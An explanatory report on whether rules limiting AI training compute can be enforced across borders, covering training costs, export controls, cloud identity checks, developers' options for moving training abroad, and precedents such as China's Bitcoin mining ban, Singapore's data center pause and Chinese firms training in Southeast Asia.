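# Moving AI training across borders, and whether cross-border controls on computing can be enforced

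## What a training run needs and where a rule can reach it

A training run is the full computation through which an AI model learns. Thousands of linked chips process a large body of text, images or other data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. The largest runs last for months and need a data center that draws as much power as a small city. Governments that want to supervise or limit the most capable models have therefore focused on computing power, or compute.

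Jurisdiction is a government's authority to make and enforce rules, and also the territory where it has that authority. Training does not have to stay inside one jurisdiction, because a developer can rent chips in another country over the internet. When one government tightens its rules, will training move to a place with looser ones? States control some goods by checking them at a point they must pass through, inspecting fish at ports and requiring export licenses for chips. If governments try to hold a limit on training across borders, can identity checks by the companies that rent out compute enforce it as well as those controls do?

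### What a run consumes

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, list data, algorithms and compute as the three technical inputs to AI, and say that skilled people are needed to produce and combine them. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) divides the cost of training into AI chips, other server hardware, networking equipment, energy and research staff.

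Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. They calculate the total by multiplying a chip's average speed in FLOP per second by the number of chip-hours, and by 3,600 to convert hours to seconds. *EngGPT2* (2026) documents these figures for a modest run. Its main stage took about 235,000 chip-hours and 5.5×10^22 FLOP, which implies an average speed of about 65 trillion operations per second for each chip. Including the later stages, the run took about 250,000 chip-hours and 5.7×10^22 FLOP, and cost around €500,000 at €2 per chip-hour.

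The largest known run as of July 2026, xAI's Grok 4, was almost nine thousand times bigger. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that it used about 5×10^26 FLOP. Compute for frontier language models, the largest of their time, has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

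Training a large AI model takes many chips. The model often does not fit in the memory of one chip or server, and training that would take months on a few systems takes days or weeks on many, as the German trade outlet Hardwareluxx explains in *MLPerf Training v6.1*. The chips also have to exchange results constantly, so developers usually keep them close together on fast links. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, the largest known AI data center, has about 550,000 Nvidia chips. The site that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle has less computing power, but it still has 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and about $35 billion in capital costs.

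The building, its power connection and its cooling are fixed in place. Staff can travel and chips can be shipped, but the chips are of little use for training without such a building at their destination. Data, code and finished weights are files, which are small relative to the effort that goes into producing them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which would fit on a portable drive.

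A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, which is longer than training runs last now or probably will in the future. Epoch AI finds that training times for frontier language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year, but that runs stop making economic sense beyond a certain length (8.6 months in its central estimate, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2), because chips and methods improve so quickly that a developer does better to start later with better ones. A developer who responds to a new rule by building a data center abroad would therefore spend longer on construction than on training, but renting existing capacity would avoid that delay.

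The final run also uses a smaller share of a developer's computing than its prominence suggests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between research and training, and inference, which is running finished models for users. It adds that in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. A rule that counts only the operations in the final run leaves out most of this computing.

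### Who stands between a developer and the chips

Several companies handle a chip before anyone trains a model on it. One company, most often Nvidia, designs it. A manufacturer then fabricates it. For the most advanced chips, the manufacturer is nearly always the Taiwanese company TSMC, which uses lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Server makers build the chips into computers, and a data center operator houses, powers and cools them. A cloud company rents out the computing time, sometimes through a reseller. One firm can fill several of these roles. Google, for example, has its own line of AI chips and owns a large fleet of them, some of which it uses for its own models and some of which it rents to others.

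*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) sorts large compute providers into scientific supercomputing centers, which are mostly government-funded; private clusters, which a company keeps for itself or rents to another; and public clouds, where many customers share machines on demand. Private clusters and public clouds have supplied most of the computing for the recent AI boom.

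Whoever possesses a chip decides who may use it, and can disconnect the user as a last resort. A renter gets only remote access, which means using chips in someone else's data center without taking possession of them. Most frontier developers rent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that OpenAI relies mainly on Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly on Amazon and Google. SpaceX, which now owns the rival developer xAI, rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

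These arrangements can involve several companies and countries. Microsoft rents some of its compute from smaller AI-focused cloud companies and rents it on to its own customers, so the company that houses the machines may not be the one that signs up the user. An American company can own chips in Malaysia and rent them to a customer whose parent company is in a third country, and each of the three governments can then claim the right to regulate part of the transaction.

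### Why compute and not data or code

Regulators could in principle target any of the inputs. The standard argument for targeting compute comes from Sastry and colleagues, who credit T. Hwang with being among the first to point to it, in 2018. They base the argument on four properties of compute. It is detectable, since a cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. It is excludable, because the holder of a chip can shut others out, whereas nobody can withdraw a published algorithm. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Compute is also quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed and memory. Finally, it comes from very few suppliers. Their ratings of the inputs, and of the finished model, are as follows.

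| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ranking rests on judgement rather than measurement, but it is hard to dispute. Excludability also distinguishes chips from fish stocks, the textbook common-pool resource, because it is hard to keep anyone with a boat from fishing.

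Of these properties, detectability deserves the most caution. A satellite image can show a data center but not what its computers are doing, and Sastry and colleagues concede that learning this would require the owners to monitor and report on their customers, which would reduce those customers' privacy. Some sites may also be underground or inside other industrial buildings. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a public database built from satellite images and permits, covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of global AI compute. Governments may be able to locate more because they can demand records that outside researchers cannot, but by this estimate a determined search from outside can leave more than half of the world's AI compute unlocated.

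Some changes since 2024 strengthen the argument. In February 2024, no publicly known model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold at which a US executive order then required developers to report. Grok 4 used five times that many. Chip production still depends on a handful of factories, and Barnett finds that most AI chips, weighted by performance, are still in relatively few large data centers.

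Better algorithms work against it by reducing the compute that a given level of capability requires. The estimates that Barnett collects run from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, so a hundredfold reduction could take anywhere from about thirteen months to a little over four years. Sastry and colleagues foresaw this trend and offered a partial answer. They argued that the best models of any given year will still need more compute than anyone has used before, so the few developers at the frontier will stay visible even as older capabilities require less compute. That answer works for rules about the frontier, but not for a rule meant to keep a fixed, dangerous capability out of reach.

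Developers can also get better results from a model after training by letting it reason for longer or sample many answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that this can use as much compute as a small training run. It says the literature treats training thresholds as a useful first screen that is not enough on its own. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Progress in distributed training may let developers split a run across sites that are each too small to attract notice. Smuggled chips leave no formal records.

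Most of this weakens rules that count the operations in a run more than it weakens rules about who may use chips in bulk, because experiments and heavy inference also need chips. Smuggling and distributed training are the exceptions, since they could keep a government from finding the hardware at all.

### Four points where a rule can attach

The simplest option is to regulate the place where the computation happens. A government can inspect a data center on its own soil, refuse it a permit or order it to stop. Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that territory matters because laws aimed at computers abroad are difficult to enforce and other states may contest them. In October 2023, they found that the six largest public cloud providers offered AI chips in only 30 countries. Almost half of the 101 cloud regions (clusters of data centers) with such chips were in China and the United States. The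 count is now old, and it covered regions rather than chips. Still, a government has nothing to inspect if its country has no data centers, and even if there are many, a developer can move its next run to a neighboring country.

A rule can also apply to any model sold in a country's market, wherever it was trained. This suits a government that hosts neither the data center nor the developer but has customers the developer wants. Lehdonvirta and colleagues give the European Union as the example. But such a rule does little to constrain a developer who keeps a model for internal use, or someone who runs a copied one. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can then run on a cluster of only a few.

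Rules can also reach the hardware as it is shipped, mainly through export controls. Under these, a government requires an export license before a listed item may go to a given place, recipient or use. An end-use control is an export rule that depends on what the item is for, whatever its destination. Many US controls also depend on the customer's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, and not only on the customer's own address. Barnett judges it considerably easier to track new chips as they leave the factory than to find those already sold, so export controls work best when applied early.

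The remaining point where a rule can apply is the provider, the company that rents out the chips. Governments can require it to carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who each customer is and who owns or controls that customer, and to act on the results. The provider can cut off access within moments. But it earns money from every customer it accepts, and Sastry and colleagues warn that this gives it a reason to grant too much access. They would therefore have regulators set the conditions and leave only the technical enforcement to the companies.

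Terms from fisheries law help to compare gates with providers. A flag state is the state that registers a fishing vessel, and a port state is the one in whose port the vessel lands its catch. An owner can pick a lenient flag, much as a developer might pick a lenient country for its data center, but the fish have to come ashore somewhere, and an inspector there can turn them away. Chips pass through something like a port when a company ships them, but rented computing time does not. The US Commerce Department's export control bureau had advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user, as the law firm WilmerHale recounts in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A US rule in effect since 19 November 2026 extends export control to some remote access, and it relies on the providers' own checks to identify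 the user.

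## What can move: the job, the chips or the company

The quickest way for a developer to move training out of a jurisdiction is to rent chips in another country. It can also ship chips abroad or build a data center there, which takes months or years. Or it can try to move the whole company, with its staff, money and model weights. A company might move its next training run abroad in response to a rule that would never make the company itself leave.

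### Sending the job to rented chips

A developer that wants to train on rented chips abroad first has to find a provider with enough linked chips free, sign a contract and pass any identity check. It then copies its data and code to the provider's storage, adapts its software to the new cluster and tests it. Its engineers can start and supervise the run remotely and copy the weights home at the end. The copying is quick. One terabyte, roughly the size of a top open model, takes about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second line, and a data set a hundred times larger takes about 22 hours.

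Distance does little harm to a training run. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts and concluded that developers outside the United States could usually send their training jobs to American data centers without losing much performance. The same should be true of jobs sent from the United States to data centers abroad. Distance matters more when people use the finished model, because they notice the delay when, for example, a voice assistant runs on a faraway server. A developer could therefore train abroad and still serve its customers from home, unless the home country also regulates models trained elsewhere.

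Some data cannot legally leave a country or region, so a job that needs it cannot run on a cluster elsewhere. Finding enough chips can also be hard. A cloud provider may offer a type of chip in a country but have only a few there. The big providers keep the numbers confidential, and some of the experts warned that certain locations have too few chips to train a large model in a reasonable time.

### Shipping chips or building a data center

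If no suitable cluster is for rent, the developer has to supply its own. It may need an export license to ship chips it already owns, and it can't use them for training until they are running in a suitable building.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimates how long a large operator typically waits between a project's approval and its first working chips.

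| Country | Months from approval to first operation |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

These figures leave out early planning and permits, and a 100-megawatt site needs roughly another year to reach full capacity. Individual projects vary a lot. OpenAI switched on the first 147 megawatts of its site in Abilene, Texas, in thirteen months, while the American company Colt began operating a smaller site in Mumbai six years after buying the land.

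The study also models the finances of a 100-megawatt data center in ten countries. A US site is worth about $10 billion over its life. A one-year delay lowers that by about $543 million, doubling the price of electricity lowers it by $441 million, and losing the usual state tax breaks lowers it by $338 million. Cheap land and labor make little difference, because computing equipment accounts for 70 to 80% of the upfront cost and sells for similar prices everywhere. The United Arab Emirates ranks first, but its sites are worth only about 3.5% more than American ones.

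Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that many of their assumptions are contestable and that the trends matter more than any one figure. If the trends are right, a government that wants to keep data centers should worry more about rules that delay construction than about rules that add a fee. In their analysis, one extra year of delay moves the United States from second place to fifth.

### Moving the company

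A company can change its legal seat with paperwork, but this does little to free it from its old government if its chips, staff and bank accounts stay behind. To escape that government's reach, it would have to set up a parent company abroad and transfer its contracts and intellectual property. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to agree to move and get visas. The company would also need banks, investors and a supply of chips that the old government could not cut off. Its model weights are the easiest part to copy, though the law may forbid exporting them.

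### When leaving pays

A developer gains by moving when the rule at home costs it more than leaving does:

C + D + V > P + T + W + pF

On the left, C is the cost of complying with the rule, D is the cost of any delay it causes, and V is the value of whatever it forbids. On the right, P is the extra price of computing abroad, T is the cost of the transfer, and W is the cost of waiting until work can start there. The last term is the expected penalty, which is the chance p that the government catches and punishes the developer, times the loss F that would follow. It is zero if the move is legal.

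Suppose a developer needs 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $43.2 million at home. If chips abroad cost 20% more, moving the job adds about $8.6 million, assuming that the transfer costs almost nothing, the foreign chips are available immediately and the move breaks no law.

| Rule at home | Cost of staying | Extra cost of training abroad | Cheaper choice |
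|---|---|---|---|
| A reporting duty | $1 million | $8.6 million | Stay |
| A review that delays the run, at a cost of $10 million | $10 million | $8.6 million | Leave, narrowly |
| A ban on a model that would earn $200 million after training costs | $200 million | $8.6 million | Leave |

The reporting duty would have to cost more than eight times as much before it moved this run. The ban would move it even at much higher computing prices. At the $10 an hour that Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume for Nvidia's newer GB200 units, the 20% premium would be $43.2 million, still far below $200 million.

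The premium understates the cost for a developer that has already committed to chips at home. If it cannot use those chips for other work or rent them out, it pays the whole foreign bill of $51.8 million on top of what they cost. That extra cost is enough to keep the delayed run at home, but not enough to keep the banned run there.

Penalties can deter a developer from moving its training abroad if the home government forbids the move as well as the model. After the $8.6 million premium, the developer still stands to gain about $191 million, so an expected penalty of that size would deter it. With a fine of $500 million, the chance of getting caught would have to be at least 38%. A government that cannot see what its companies rent abroad may not catch them that often, which is one reason to ask the companies that rent out the chips to check who is using them.

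The same condition leads to a different result for hardware. A data center abroad would not be worth building to save one $200 million model, since a year's delay to a 100-megawatt site costs more than twice as much. Building one could make sense for a developer that expects a ban to last through many training runs.

### Where the chips are now

All of this depends on whether chips are available abroad, and most of them are in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an October 2026 estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself, which leaves roughly 18% for all other countries. The estimate is based on customs records, which smuggling may distort. An earlier Epoch AI count, based on known clusters, found a similar American share in May 2025, about three-quarters, but a larger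 Chinese share of 15%.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union's share of AI computing power below 5%. They find that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than the single Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana. They know of no major AI cluster operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit that converts other chips to the performance of Nvidia's H100. The 18 percent outside the United States and China would be about 3 million. This is only a rough guide, because the estimates of the total and the share may not cover the same chips or dates. The 10,000 chips in the example would be about a third of one percent of the compute outside the two countries. A developer that wanted to match the 550,000 chips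 of Colossus 2 would need at least a sixth of that compute, in closely linked chips, even if Colossus 2's chips were no faster than an H100.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues sorted countries by the AI chips that public cloud providers offered there in October 2023, though the distribution has changed since. The "Compute North" had chips good enough for training. It included the United States, China and 15 other countries, all in the Global North except India. Another 13 countries, the "Compute South", had older chips better suited to running finished models. The rest of the world, the "Compute Desert", had no public cloud AI chips. Only nine cloud regions offered the H100, then the most powerful chip for training, and eight of them were in the United States.

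The United Arab Emirates was in the Desert in that census but now leads the Carnegie ranking, so a country can become a plausible destination within three years. The divide looks much the same elsewhere. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, counts 32 countries with data centers for advanced AI development and more than 150 with none.

Free capacity abroad is scarcer than the number of chips suggests, mainly because power is limited. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a grid connection takes roughly three years in Scotland and can take five or more in the rest of the United Kingdom. More than half of South Korea's power upgrade projects have run late in recent years. Some developers are reportedly giving up on Germany's congested grid and turning to Belgium. Companies can generate their own power on site for a while, but Phillips-Robins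 and colleagues consider this a partial solution at best.

Chips are also scarce. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that chip production now limits how fast anyone can add AI compute, and that new factories take years to build. A developer equipping a foreign site therefore has to compete with every American data center for chips. Some existing clusters are unavailable too, because other customers have reserved them for several years. But Epoch AI judges that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, so a rich developer may be able to outbid the current users of a foreign cluster, at a premium that could be well above 20%.

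The Gulf also carries a risk of war. The Carnegie ranking leaves out the recent war between the United States and Iran, which disrupted Emirati ports. The study includes one estimate of a nineteen-fold rise in the price of war insurance, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. In its scenario of a prolonged war, the United Arab Emirates drops to sixth place.

A foreign site that is big enough for frontier training today may not remain so. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A country would have to keep building at that pace to host frontier training for more than a run or two.

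Chips abroad may also belong to a company from the country the developer is trying to leave. ITU reports that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centers that other organizations use for AI work. Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out that providers must obey the laws of both their home country and the country where their machines are. Under the US Cloud Act of 2018, American police can demand data from an American company wherever it stores that data. If an American developer rents chips from an American provider in Malaysia, the US government can still give orders to both companies.

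### Whether a frontier company could leave the United States

The 2026 essay *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that the president could use existing powers to stop such a company from leaving. It considers a company that wants to escape American control entirely, and so would have to take its chips, employees, money and intellectual property with it.

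Export regulations already cover the chips, and the president can change the list of controlled items without going to Congress. Taking a controlled chip out of the country counts as an export even if nobody sells it, so a company could not ship its own machines to its own building abroad if the government objected.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act also lets the president freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign party has an interest. The act requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, though Redwood Research says this condition is usually interpreted broadly. These powers would matter even if a company left its chips behind, because it would almost certainly need to deal with foreign landlords, banks or suppliers. The government could block payments to them and forbid the transfer of model weights. Managers who disobeyed could go to prison.

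A frontier company could not move abroad unnoticed either. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, but the company would have to move millions, along with much of its staff. American banks, cloud companies and shippers would break the law by helping it.

The company might then abandon its American assets and start again. Redwood Research thinks this would cost the company its place at the frontier unless it was already far ahead. Washington could press chip manufacturers not to supply it by threatening their access to American equipment and software. Any international bank that wants to do business in the United States would also have to refuse it, which would make even paying salaries hard. If the company secretly took its model weights along, investigators would notice a very capable model appearing without the long training runs normally needed to produce one.

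The legal and financial parts of this argument are persuasive. The weakest factual point is the location of the chips, because Redwood Research says it found no good estimates of where each frontier company's compute is. Epoch AI's 72% figure supports the claim for the country as a whole, but it does not measure how much compute any one company uses abroad.

A bigger uncertainty is whether a president would want to use these powers. Redwood Research expects that one would, and argues that even an administration relaxed about chip sales would object to a company leaving. Chip sales bring profits to American companies and keep other countries dependent on American suppliers. A departing company offers neither benefit and would be hard to force back.

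In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call this the first US export control on an AI model rather than on chips. It shows that the executive branch can act against a leading developer overnight. But by 1 July, less than three weeks later, the department had reversed its ban on Fable 5. Controls that can be dropped that quickly are a less certain barrier to moving than the law alone would suggest, although a company could hardly plan a move on the hope that officials would change their minds.

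Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose such controls, also report that up to 70% of the technical staff at leading American developers were born abroad. Redwood Research concedes that the government probably could not stop individuals from leaving with their own money, but doubts that what they remember would be enough to compete with the companies they left. That seems right as long as they cannot get chips, but export law still has less control over people than over any other part of a company.

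The argument also covers less than its title may suggest. It is about whole companies that want to escape American control, but a training job can leave while the company stays. Whether moving the job avoids a rule depends on what the rule covers. A federal rule that applies to American companies wherever they train would still cover a job sent to Malaysia. If the rule applies only to data centers on American soil, or if only one state adopts it, moving the job may be enough. The Biden administration issued a rule that would have made companies keep at least half of their compute in the United States, but the government has since rescinded it. Redwood Research expects a backlash against a gradual departure too, but it would be harder to say when a series of foreign data centers amounted to a departure.

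Few other governments could do what the argument describes. Britain or Germany could stop a company from shipping chips out of the country, but could not cut it off from most of the world's banks or make Nvidia refuse to sell it new chips in a neighboring country. The Netherlands and Taiwan have some leverage because of ASML and TSMC, but mainly over the making of new chips. Chinese developers already use data centers abroad, and speakers in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* described ByteDance as an example. So if a middle-sized country adopted a strict training limit alone, a company might be able to move abroad along with its training.

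### Threats to leave

Companies can also use the possibility of leaving to bargain over a rule before it takes effect. Two well-documented cases center on OpenAI.

In May 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply (Perrigo, 2023). The EU's industry commissioner, Thierry Breton, answered that there was "no point in attempting blackmail" (Malay Mail, 2023). Two days after the warning, Altman wrote that OpenAI had "no plans to leave" (DW, 2023).

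The threat was weak because OpenAI would have suffered most of the harm. The Decoder (2023) noted that leaving Europe would have handed Google a market of more than 500 million customers. OpenAI was also threatening to stop selling there, and moving its training elsewhere would not have kept that market. The EU went ahead with the law, and its transparency duties have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, as Graylin and Rosenwasser record. Altman had told Reuters that he had heard the draft would be "pulled back", so he may have been hoping for a softer text all along, though the quick retreat does not show whether he got one.

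The California case turned out differently. In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware were investigating OpenAI's plan to restructure its business around a for-profit company. Investors had put in about $19 billion that they could have asked to have back if the restructuring failed. SFist (2025) relayed a September *Wall Street Journal* report, based on unnamed sources, that executives had discussed leaving California as a "last-ditch" option. OpenAI denied it. According to Bisnow, a property news service, the company had reportedly been looking for another 200,000 to 300,000 square feet of space that summer, which makes an imminent departure seem unlikely.

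The parties settled in October, when Attorney General Rob Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, on conditions that included several about safety and oversight. Asianet Newsable, again drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Altman had told Bonta he would neither leave the state nor sue it if Bonta blocked the plan. OpenAI had spent months presenting itself as the heart of California's economy, which the outlet interpreted as a subtle hint about the jobs and capital the state would lose if the company left.

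The signed agreement, which the California Attorney General (2025) published, commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters in the state, subject to its directors' legal duties to the company and its mission. OpenAI must also give 21 days' notice before it agrees to move them. The commitment is therefore not absolute, and the notice period mainly gives the state time to respond rather than a veto.

Redwood Research concludes that AI companies cannot use relocation as leverage. That may be true of leaving the United States, but no export control applies to a move from California to Texas. OpenAI's promise to stay seems to have mattered to California, although the evidence available to outsiders cannot show how much it influenced Bonta. The agreement concerns only the company's headquarters and does not mention where it trains its models. By December 2025, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was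 already running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips.

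## Where computing went when rules tightened

Governments have pushed large amounts of computing across borders, though rarely on purpose. China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, and many miners took their machines abroad. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019, and a large data center industry grew just across the border in Malaysia. The United States restricted sales of its best AI chips to China, and Chinese developers rented the same chips in Southeast Asia. Of these cases, only the last involved training AI models, but the miners' moves are the best documented.

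Leakage is the increase in an activity abroad divided by the reduction a rule achieved at home. It is 100% if everything the rule drove out reappears abroad, and zero if the activity stops. In each case, it is hard to know how much the activity would have grown abroad without the rule.

### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin miners compete to add the next batch of transactions to the currency's shared ledger. Their machines guess trillions of times a second at a number that meets a set condition, and the first miner to find one earns new bitcoin. The hashrate is the total speed of this guessing, so a country's share of it shows how much of the computing happens there.

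In May 2021 a committee of China's State Council called for a crackdown on Bitcoin mining. Over the following weeks, provincial authorities, including those of Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang and Sichuan, ordered miners to close, and in September the central government confirmed the ban nationwide. The Cambridge Bitcoin Electricity Consumption Index, run by a research center at the University of Cambridge, gives these shares of the world's hashrate:

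| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% |

The August column makes the move look faster than it was. When China's share falls to zero, every other country's share rises even if it adds no machines. The United States had 17 of the 54 percentage points outside China in April, so China's exit alone would have raised its share from 17% to 31%, which is most of the rise to 35%.

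The worldwide total is a better guide. Cambridge reported that it fell by 38% in June and then recovered by 20% over July and August, which would leave it at about three-quarters of its old level. On those figures, leakage after about three months was a little under 50%, meaning that machines outside China had replaced that share of what China lost.

Even that was probably too high, because some of the machines had never left China. The country's reported share jumped from zero to 22% in September. Miners could hardly have rebuilt an industry of that size in a month, and Cambridge concluded that many had probably kept working in secret, using VPNs to make their machines appear to be in other countries. Some of the growth reported abroad that summer was therefore probably mining in China.

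By January 2022 the worldwide total had passed its April level, though China's share had fallen by more than half. Leakage calculated at that point exceeds 100%, so some of the increase outside China must have been new growth. American mining companies had been expanding for years before the ban, and bitcoin's record price in November 2021 would have attracted new machines regardless.

Individual miners did move fast. BIT Mining, a Chinese operator, lost its power supply in Sichuan in June 2021 and reported within days that its first 320 machines had arrived in Kazakhstan. Few AI developers could do the same. A mining machine is about the size of a large shoebox and draws around three kilowatts. It works independently of every other machine, so it needs only electricity, fans and an ordinary internet connection. A miner can put several hundred of them in a shipping container next to a power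 plant, and can start earning with half of them even if the rest arrive a month late.

A training cluster depends on fast links between its chips, so splitting it up removes most of its value. A rack of 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips also draws around 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, which an empty warehouse does not have. The speed at which cryptocurrency miners moved is therefore close to the upper limit for computing hardware, though a developer that rents chips abroad doesn't have to move hardware at all.

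Even miners struggled to find enough electricity. Kazakhstan's grid ran short that autumn, and its operator began rationing power to miners. By January the country had lost more than a quarter of the share of global mining it held in August. Some of those miners had to move twice in a year.

The move also made the electricity used for mining more carbon-intensive. De Vries, Gallersdörfer and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint* that its carbon intensity rose about 17%, from an average of 478 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour in 2020 to 558 in August 2021. The share from renewable sources fell from about 42% to 25%. Chinese miners had used cheap hydropower in Sichuan and Yunnan during the rainy season, and the places that gained mining after the ban relied more on coal and gas.

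De Vries and colleagues calculated this by combining the Cambridge shares with the average power mix in each place. Their August figure therefore assumes that nobody was mining in China, but Cambridge's later data cast doubt on that. If the hidden miners were using small hydropower plants, the true increase was smaller. It still seems that there was an increase in 2021, but it may not have lasted. In a 2025 Cambridge survey, miners reported that about 52% of their electricity came from renewable or nuclear sources.

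That survey placed 75% of the respondents' mining in the United States. But the respondents had less than half of the world's hashrate, and miners operating illegally in China had little reason to respond. Hashrate Index, a mining data service that Reuters cited in November 2025, estimated that China still had about 14% of the world's mining more than four years after the ban, third behind the United States and Russia. Mining machines are also easier to hide than a cluster large enough to train a frontier model, because they are small and need no special building.

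### Data centers after Singapore's pause

Singapore tightened its rules for a different reason, which was to limit electricity use. The country has little room for power plants, and in 2019 it stopped approving new data centers. The pause ended in 2022, but the government has released little new capacity since, according to ServerNews' *По бумагам всё чисто*, a Russian article based on reporting by the Taiwanese outlet DigiTimes. New sites must also meet a strict efficiency standard that limits the whole building's power draw to 1.3 times that of its computers.

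Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, had space and cheaper power. According to ServerNews, industrial electricity in Malaysia costs at most half as much as in Singapore, and the government offers tax breaks and a single office for permits. The research firm DC Byte counted about 10 megawatts of data center capacity in Johor in 2021 and more than a gigawatt in 2024, although most of the 2024 capacity was still planned or under construction. In Malaysia as a whole, the data center industry's direct contribution to the economy was on course to grow from 900 million ringgit in 2021 to 14.1 billion in 2025.

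This shift took operators years and involved moving very little. Existing sites in Singapore kept running through the pause, but operators put their next buildings elsewhere.

The pause cannot account for all of Johor's growth. Singapore's technology regulator said in 2024 that the country had more than 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity, built over decades. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, expects to have 960 megawatts in Johor by 2027, about two-thirds of that total. Singapore would not have found room for that much under any permit policy, and ByteDance would have had good reasons to choose cheaper power anyway. Much of the building also came after the pause ended, when demand for AI was rising everywhere.

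Singapore's pause probably mattered most at the start, when it sent the first operators across the strait. They brought the power lines, fiber links and contractors that made the next project easier. This effect is hard to measure because nobody knows which early projects had first sought a site in Singapore.

Judging by prices, some customers seem not to have accepted Johor as a substitute for Singapore. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI boom sends Hong Kong data centre prices soaring*, a Bloomberg report from August 2026, gives wholesale rents of $300 to $490 per kilowatt in Singapore, where supply is tight, compared with at most $180 in Hong Kong. Singapore's landlords could not have charged so much if every customer had been willing to move to Johor, an hour's drive north. Banks and other companies that need very quick responses tend to pay to stay close to their users and to each other.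 A training run doesn't need to be close to users, so it is among the easiest work to move.

A similar restriction in Dublin did not stop growth at home. Ireland's grid operator, EirGrid, effectively stopped offering new data center connections in the Dublin area from around the start of 2022, and expected this to last until 2028. But data centers' share of the country's metered electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, according to the Central Statistics Office. Operators filled their existing buildings, using power that their contracts already entitled them to. The figures cover all of Ireland, although most of its data centers are around Dublin, and they do not count projects that went to other countries instead. Leakage is hard to define here because it is measured relative to a reduction at home, and there was no reduction.

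A limit on new training capacity could work the same way. If it exempts existing data centers, developers may be able to grow for years before they need to look abroad, and the limit would have little effect in the meantime.

### Chinese developers in Southeast Asia

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese companies began renting access to such chips within months. By March 2023 the voice recognition company iFlytek, which Washington had blacklisted in 2019, was renting access to Nvidia's A100 chips, according to two employees who spoke to the *Financial Times*. Slashdot's *Chinese AI Groups Use Cloud Services To Evade US Chip Export Controls* excerpts the newspaper's report. The chips may have been inside China, where companies had bought A100s legally before the controls, so the report doesn't show how soon Chinese companies began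 renting abroad.

The evidence for training abroad is firmer from 2025. In April, the Trump administration restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Seven months later, The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, a reprint of a *Financial Times* report, said offshore training had risen steadily since then. Two people with direct knowledge said that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in data centers across Southeast Asia. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao were among the best-performing models in the world.

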